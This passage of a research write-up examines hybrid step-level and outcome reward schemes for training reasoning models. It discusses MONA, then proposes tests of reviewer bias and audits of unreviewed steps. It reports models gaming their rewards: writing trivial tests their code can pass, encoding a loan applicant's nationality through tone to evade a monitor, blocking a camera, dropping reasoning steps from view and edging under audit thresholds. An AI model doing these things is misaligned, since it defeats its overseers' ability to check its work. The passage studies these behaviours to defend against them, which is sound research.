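Some critics would avoid hybrid schemes altogether. Their concern draws on OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), which reported that penalizing a model's "bad thoughts" left most of the misbehavior in place and taught the model to hide its intent. In an online discussion of that work, one commenter argued that process-based and outcome-based feedback are fine separately but should not be mixed. The combination could be worse than either part, according to the escape argument, because the outcome reward makes a flawed method worth using and the step penalty favors whichever version of it the reviewer fails to recognize.

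Another commenter replied that step rewards alone don't solve the problem. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a step also gets credit for the rewards that follow it, so a policy can use an early step to make later ones easier to get approved. Suppose a policy can solve the assigned problem or quietly replace it with an easier one:

| Approach | First step | Five later steps | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
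| Solve the assigned problem | +1 | +0.4 each | 3 |
| Replace it with an easier one | −1 | +1 each | 4 |

The reviewer correctly rejects the replacement, but the total reward is still higher with it. If training reinforced the first step based only on its own score, the policy would learn to solve the assigned problem. The reply was therefore that step rewards are safe only if training reinforces each step without regard to later ones.

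### MONA: optimizing each step separately

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, developed this idea at Google DeepMind. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". At each step, MONA ignores later rewards and maximizes only

r^I + r^A

where r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. The policy can still learn to plan ahead, but only through plans whose value the overseer can see in advance.

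MONA still allows a reward for the final result, but that reward reinforces only the last step, where the policy produces the result. In the example with three routes, the choice of route would then depend entirely on approval. If familiar steps average +0.8 and blank ones get 0, the policy learns the familiar route. This blocks the flawed route but also the better one, so success stays at 60% instead of rising to 70%. The approval has to include positive credit, because with penalties alone the familiar step would average −0.1 and a blank step would still score higher.

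#### The experiments

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, using the same rewards for both. In the first, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A language model judged whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, and then code that passed them without solving the problem. It earned high measured reward but scored low on hidden tests, while the MONA model earned less measured reward and did better on the hidden tests. Each method had ten training runs.

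The loan experiment is closer to a hybrid scheme. A model summarized a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the applicant using only the summary. A second model penalized any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the sign of the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time.

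With ordinary training, the model almost never triggered the penalty but still scored higher than it could have without using nationality. It had learned to convey the applicant's nationality through the tone of the summary. For a Welsh applicant it described the ratio of debt to income as very low, and for an otherwise identical English applicant it warned about the lack of disposable income. When the researchers changed only the nationality in the applications, the model's performance dropped sharply. The MONA model's performance did not, and it scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

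The last setting was a simple grid in which an agent earns a reward of 1 for pushing a box into a hole. A camera ends the task when it detects the first box going in. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera with one box and then push both boxes in. A fully myopic agent with good approval pushed in one box, as intended. When the approval was noisy, the agent had to look a few steps ahead to do the task at all, but within some range of lookahead it still did the task without blocking the camera.

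These results depend on calculating approval without using outcomes. In another version of the loan experiment, the researchers calculated approval by letting a frozen model make the loan decision and checking the result. The policy again learned to encode nationality, because summaries that led to profitable decisions earned more approval. Many PRMs have the same weakness because they are trained on Monte Carlo labels, which also come from completing the solution and checking the answer. Using such a PRM as the overseer therefore doesn't provide MONA's protection.

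#### What MONA gives up

MONA does not stop a policy from cheating within a single step. In the programming task, the policy could still write code that recognizes each test and returns the expected answer. The designer has to make steps small enough for the overseer to judge, which could be difficult with a very capable model.

MONA's larger drawback is that it limits capability. Farquhar and colleagues cite Move 37, from AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol. Top players first thought the move was a mistake and only later understood that it was brilliant. A human overseer would not have approved it in advance, so an agent trained with MONA would probably never have learned it. The researchers deliberately accept this limit, which selective supervision is meant to avoid.

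A compromise is to let each step learn from the rewards of the next M steps and use approval for everything beyond that. In the grid experiment, a longer horizon tended to improve performance but also made blocking the camera more likely. A designer can therefore limit how far back the outcome reward reaches, as well as choose which steps to review.

Farquhar and colleagues advised developers to try more monitoring before MONA, and to consider MONA where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable. They did not recommend it for the systems of January 2025. They also warned that a developer who trains against a monitor with ordinary reinforcement learning must be willing to tolerate encoded reasoning. For a hybrid scheme, this suggests using MONA on the few steps that could do serious harm and training the rest on the outcome reward.

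### Experiments that come close to measuring the escape

A direct test would train the same policy at several levels of review coverage, then have experts check whether flawed steps had moved to the places reviewers skipped. A search found no such experiment, and the closest ones each leave out an important part.

The loan experiment shows that a policy can learn to satisfy a step penalty while still encoding the forbidden information, but it is weaker evidence that the penalty caused the encoding. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty's sign and rewarded the model for mentioning nationality. The model still didn't mention it and still encoded it in the tone of the summary. Farquhar and colleagues think this is because the original model already tended to avoid the subject. The outcome reward was enough to produce the encoding, so removing the step penalty would not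 have prevented it.

Wang and colleagues tested whether a policy would keep its responses just short of triggering an audit. In one version, the system audited a response only if two reward models disagreed about it by more than a fixed amount. The researchers then looked for an unusual number of disagreement scores just below that threshold, a method economists use to detect tax avoidance. They found 3.7% more responses than expected there, compared with an excess of 0.1% under random audits, which have no threshold.

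The difference of 3.6 points has a 95% interval from −0.2 to 7.6, so it could be due to chance. Audits did not become less frequent overall, as the share of responses audited rose from the intended 5% to 8.2%. Targeted audits had the highest win rate of any partial audit, at 0.731. At this scale, any avoidance was too small to outweigh the benefit of the audits.

Under stronger pressure, models do remove steps from their written reasoning. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) describes training a model to solve simple equations with an added reward for written reasoning that a monitor rejects. The model learned to leave out some steps and do them internally, but it sometimes got them wrong, and accuracy fell from almost 100% to about 60%. This suggests a limit on how much reasoning training will move out of view, since a model that needs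 to write out its steps loses outcome reward when it stops. The limit weakens as models become able to do more steps internally. The experiment also rewarded rejection directly, which no sensible review scheme would do.

Written reasoning can also become less informative without any step reward. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, trained three models on three tasks in which the reward favored something other than the intended behavior. The models' reasoning was still about the intended task, while their outputs exploited the reward. A designer who finds this pattern under a hybrid scheme can therefore attribute it to selective review only if a policy trained on the same outcome reward alone shows less of it.

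## Testing a scheme for blocked methods and missed errors

A selective scheme may penalize sound methods that its reviewers don't recognize, or miss errors in the steps it doesn't supervise. Final-answer accuracy can stay high in both cases, so most of the testing has to examine individual steps.

### 1. Train four policies that differ only in supervision

All four runs should start from the same checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) and use the same tasks, number of rollouts and number of updates.

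| Training run | Steps that get a step reward | What the run is for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outcome only | None | Seeing what the policy learns without step review |
| Every step | All | Seeing whether full review blocks methods |
| Chosen steps | Those the trigger selects | Testing the scheme itself |
| Random steps | The same number, chosen at random | Seeing whether the choice of steps matters |

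The random run, which is easy to leave out, separates the effect of the trigger from the effect of adding step rewards at all. Suppose accuracy on new problems is 60% with outcome rewards only and 66% when the trigger chooses which steps to reward. If rewarding random steps also gives 66%, the step rewards helped but the trigger contributed nothing. If it gives 61%, the trigger accounts for most of the gain.

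The number of triggered steps changes during training, so the random run has to match it at each update. If the trigger selects 400 steps in one update, the random run should review 400 steps in the corresponding update. The designer should also count the penalties in each run. A trigger that targets errors will usually produce more penalties than random selection, and the extra penalties alone could make the policy more cautious.

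Each run needs several seeds, since even five per method were too few to show whether the penalty in *RLVP* had lowered success on TerminalBench. The designer then compares accuracy on unseen problems, the share of right answers with sound reasoning, and the number of different solution methods that succeed. The reviewer that supplied the training rewards must not also judge whether the reasoning is sound, or the run with every step reviewed will look better than it is.

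### 2. Track coverage and the successes that depend on unreviewed steps

Review coverage is the share of steps that a reviewer judged. The designer should measure it at regular checkpoints on a fixed set of tasks, and count tokens as well as steps in case the policy starts to merge or split its steps.

Coverage alone doesn't show how much the unreviewed steps matter. In the coin solution, a reviewer who leaves only step 3 blank has covered 80% of the steps, but the answer depends on step 3 because no other step connects the infinite sum to the coin. Similarly, 90% coverage of 100 successful ten-step rollouts leaves 100 steps blank. If those blanks fill ten whole rollouts, at most 10% of the successes depend on unreviewed steps, but if each rollout has one blank, all the successes might.

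Measuring this dependence requires listing the earlier results each step uses and tracing back from the final answer. If the trace reaches a blank step, the success depends on unreviewed work. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) describe a format that would supply such a list. A language model rewrites a proof as separate modules, each with its premises, its conclusion and links to the earlier conclusions it uses. They designed the format for checking proofs. The rewriting can introduce mistakes, so a person should compare some rewritten solutions with the originals.

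Coverage can also fall for harmless reasons. *VeriGate* reviews steps only when every attempt at a task fails, so its coverage should drop as the policy improves. For each unreviewed step, the designer should therefore record whether the trigger didn't select it, the reviewer abstained or the PRM was too uncertain.

### 3. Measure how often sound but unusual solutions lose reward

For this test, experts collect pairs of sound solutions to the same problem, one using a familiar method and the other an unusual one. The scheme's reviewer then judges both.

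The two solutions must solve the same problem because PRMs also reject more correct solutions when problems are hard. The final PRM of Xie and colleagues wrongly found an error in 5% of correct solutions to grade-school problems from GSM8K and in 38% of correct solutions to much harder problems from Omni-MATH. If the unusual solutions came from harder problems, difficulty alone could explain why a PRM rejected them more often.

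Suppose the reviewer judges 100 pairs. It rejects only the unusual solution in 18 pairs, only the familiar one in 3, both in 2 and neither in 77. The false-alarm rate is 20% for unusual solutions and 5% for familiar ones. If the reviewer had no bias, each of the 21 pairs with different verdicts would be like a coin toss, and the probability of 18 or more going against the unusual solution would be about 0.0007. The designer should also calculate the advantages these verdicts produce, since GRPO can turn a small penalty into a large one.

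#### How graders treat unconventional solutions

Several studies suggest that this bias is real, but none of them used matched pairs, so its size is unknown. *When LLMs Help* (Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) compared graders on 30 students' answers to a five-part proof question. Graduate and undergraduate teaching assistants chose the same rubric item for solution quality 87% of the time. OpenAI's o3-mini, which had the instructor's solution, agreed with the graduate assistants 67% of the time, and only 33% on the last part. The model sometimes marked answers down for taking a very different approach from the instructor's. It also penalized students for skipping steps that the course allowed them to skip, and the study doesn't separate the two effects.

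Removing the reference solution may make a grader more likely to miss errors in polished proofs. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) examined the proofs whose grades changed most when its automatic grader had no reference. Of the 20 largest disagreements, 80% involved polished proofs with fundamental logical errors. *RefGrader* (2025) got better results by using several reference solutions. One grading prompt in *QED-Nano* (2026) keeps the reference but describes it as "an anchor for sufficiency, not exclusivity".

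A grader can also penalize an unusual solution too heavily for a small slip. In one case from *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, a solution used a valid coordinate method but mislabeled a point, and the automatic grader treated all the later relations as unjustified.

Some labeling rules create the bias themselves. Judges for *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) were instructed to reject any proof that cited an obscure theorem they couldn't immediately find online. This guards against invented theorems, but it also rejects sound proofs that rely on little-known ones.

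Human experts aren't a neutral standard either. In *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013) asked 109 research mathematicians to judge one calculus argument. The mathematicians disagreed substantially about its validity, and those who rejected it were more confident than those who accepted it. In *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, Weber and Czocher (2019) found strong agreement on typical proofs by standard methods, but not on controversial methods such as inferences from pictures. At least two experts should therefore approve each unusual solution before it enters the test set, and one expert's confident rejection shouldn't settle the matter.

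### 4. Plant errors in familiar and unfamiliar steps

The designer next plants the same kind of error in both solutions of each pair. Some of these errors should leave the final answer right, because the outcome reward can't catch them. Here are two for the infinite sum from the coin example:

| Solution | Planted claim | Why the claim is wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Familiar algebra | The terms n/2^n shrink to zero, so the sum is finite. | The terms of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … also shrink to zero, but that sum is infinite. |
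| Coin argument | A head is certain to come eventually, so the average number of tosses is finite. | A wait can be certain to end and still have an infinite average. |

The sum really is finite and the answer is still 2, but both solutions now give a false reason.

The test set should also include unaltered copies, or a reviewer that rejects everything will get a perfect score. An error should count as caught only if the reviewer identifies it. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared models with experts on 888 proofs in advanced mathematics. GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs, but the figure fell to 55.1% when its explanation also had to match the experts' analysis.

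If the reviewer catches 80 of 100 errors in familiar steps and 50 of 100 in unfamiliar ones, the gap is 30 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 17 to 43 if the verdicts are independent. With only 20 errors of each kind, the same rates would give an interval of about 2 to 58.

*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) hints at what such a test might find. Ten of its 21 difficult proofs were invalid, and a model that reviewed each proof as a whole caught eight of them. The two it missed used a rigorous style to present false claims about mathematics the model didn't know well. Two misses are far too few to estimate a rate.

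Planted errors may also differ from those a policy makes on its own. For that reason, *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used only errors that occurred naturally in models' solutions. A designer can add natural errors to the test set as experts find them in the policy's rollouts.

### 5. Audit a random sample of the unreviewed steps

Stronger reviewers or a proof checker judge a random sample of the steps that the scheme left unreviewed. These audits should not affect the reward, unlike audits meant to deter flawed reasoning, so that the policy can't adapt to the auditors.

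If a share f of the unreviewed steps is flawed, the chance that n randomly chosen steps contain no flaw is (1 − f)^n. For 300 steps, this chance drops to 5% when

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

If the auditors find no flaw in 300 steps, the designer can say with 95% confidence that the flaw rate is below about 1%. When n steps contain no flaws, the bound is approximately 3/n, so a bound of 0.1% takes about 3,000 steps. If the auditors find three flaws in 300 steps, the bound rises to about 2.6%. The calculation assumes independent draws, so 300 steps from 30 rollouts would provide less information than 300 steps from different rollouts.

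The bound applies only to the checkpoint that produced the steps, because further training changes what the policy writes. If the auditors check 300 steps at each of five checkpoints and find no flaws, the 1,500 steps bound the average flaw rate over the five checkpoints at about 0.2%, but the bound for the latest checkpoint is still 1%. Each additional bound is also another chance to be wrong, so the designer needs about 530 clean steps at each of ten checkpoints to be 95% confident that all ten 1% bounds hold.

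Auditors need to be able to leave a step undecided. If they find 280 steps sound, none flawed and 20 undecided, the flaw rate could be as high as about 9.5%, because all the undecided steps might be flawed.

A proof checker gives firmer verdicts, but only on some steps. Barkallah and colleagues note that formal libraries are far from covering modern research mathematics and that formalizing a research result can take months or years. The steps a checker can settle will tend to come from well-covered areas, so the designer should report what share of steps the checker settled.

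### How many errors the auditors miss

The 1% bound also assumes that the auditors catch every flaw in the sample. If they catch only a fraction d of the flaws, finding none in a sample of 300 bounds the flaw rate at about 1%/d. Benchmarks of step and proof verification give some idea of d.

For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit and colleagues collected 200 solutions to 80 recent competition problems from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Human experts spent more than 500 hours judging the 1,860 steps and marked 780 as wrong. They counted a step as wrong if it contained a mistake, lacked enough justification or relied on an earlier mistake. Pandit and colleagues then tested 29 models as reviewers. Their main score, balanced F1, is the harmonic mean of the share of correct steps approved and the share of wrong steps rejected, so a model that approves everything scores zero.

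GPT-5 scored highest at judging steps, with 85.8. By inference from the published scores, Gemini 2.5 Pro approved about 88% of the sound steps and rejected 79% of the flawed ones, while GPT-4.1 approved about 98% and rejected 14%. If an audit of 300 steps flagged none, the upper bound on the flaw rate would therefore be about 1.3% with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the auditor and about 7% with GPT-4.1.

PRMs did poorly on *Hard2Verify*. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 37.3 there at finding the first error in a solution, compared with 78.3 on ProcessBench. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) partly attributes PRMs' tendency to approve plausible errors to training data in which correct steps outnumber flawed ones.

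Reviewers may also favor solutions like their own. Gemini 2.5 Pro approved 92.9% of the correct steps in its own solutions but 85.1% of those in GPT-5's. The gap could reflect a bias against unfamiliar reasoning, or GPT-5's steps may have been harder to check.

Kong and colleagues tested newer models on whole proofs at undergraduate and doctoral level:

| Model | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected |
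| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.9% | 73.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.0% | 49.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% |

GPT-5.5 would miss fewer errors than Claude Opus 4.8 but block more valid proofs. It rejected 95 valid proofs, and Kong and colleagues attributed 94 of these rejections to excessive strictness, such as treating an equivalent formulation or a customary omission as a serious error. A designer might use a strict model to look for missed errors, then have experts check its rejections before concluding that the steps were flawed.

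Running the same model repeatedly helps only if its mistakes vary. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) describes a proof with a human reference grade of 5 out of 7. A model gave it 7 in all 16 attempts, so voting could not have corrected the grade. Kong and colleagues had more success with a verifier they trained on expert annotations. When they accepted a proof only if it passed all eight runs, the share of invalid proofs rejected rose from 77.0% to 85.0%, while the share of valid proofs accepted fell by two percentage points.

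Error detection drops again on research mathematics. With eight runs of GPT-5.4 mini, Barkallah and colleagues caught around 90% of the flawed steps in *Hard2Verify* but missed roughly 40% of the known errors in 100 research papers. They also tested GPT-5.5 on 16 research-level proofs in which referees had identified 24 errors. A single run found 54% of the errors in the original text and 66% after the proofs were rewritten as modules. Even with a 66% detection rate, an audit that found no errors in 300 steps would only put an upper bound of about 1.5% on the flaw rate.

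### Reading the results together

| Review coverage | Flaw rate in audits | Methods | Likely reading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Falling | Stable | New ones appear | The policy is finding sound methods that reviewers can't yet judge |
| Falling | Rising | New ones may appear | Flawed reasoning is escaping review |
| Stable | Stable | No new ones | The ceiling remains |
| Stable | Rising | Any | Flaws are growing in steps that the scheme never covered |

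The number of flawed unreviewed steps can rise even if the flaw rate stays the same. If the unreviewed share of 10,000 steps grows from 10% to 30% and the flaw rate stays at 1%, that number rises from 10 to 30. Small changes in the audit results may also be due to chance. An increase from 3 flaws in 300 steps to 5 means little, but an increase to 15 would be hard to explain by chance.

The ceiling interpretation depends on the results of the outcome-only run. If that policy also finds no new methods, the tasks may not require any, or the model may be unable to find them. If it finds some and the policy with selective review finds none, the step rewards are the likely cause. A high false-alarm rate on sound but unusual solutions would strengthen that conclusion.

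A policy can also escape step supervision without lowering coverage. *Unlocking Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning via Process Reward Model* (2025) describes policies that avoided the PRM's scrutiny by turning to conservative analyses and concise answers. A policy that leaves out its riskiest steps could keep its coverage high, so the designer should track solution length and check whether each step still follows from those before it.

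### Which tests published schemes have run

Published work on selective schemes has concentrated on comparing accuracy. The closest existing tests leave these gaps:

| Test | Closest published work | What is missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Four training runs | *VeriGate* and VPPO each compared outcome rewards, selective step rewards and broader use of step rewards | A run with the same number of steps chosen at random |
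| Coverage and dependence | Wang and colleagues tracked the share of whole responses that they audited | Coverage of steps, and successes that depend on unreviewed ones |
| Sound but unusual solutions | *VeriGate* plotted low PRM scores for many right answers | Expert checks of which solutions were sound and which were unusual |
| Planted errors | *RLVP* measured how many violations a critic caught | A comparison of familiar and unfamiliar steps |
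| Audit of unreviewed steps | Annotators for Uesato and colleagues checked right answers after outcome-only training | The same check on a policy trained with selective review |

The tests with unusual solutions and planted errors take the least work to add, because they need only the reviewer and a set of expert-checked solutions. A designer can run both before training starts, while a biased reviewer is still easy to replace.
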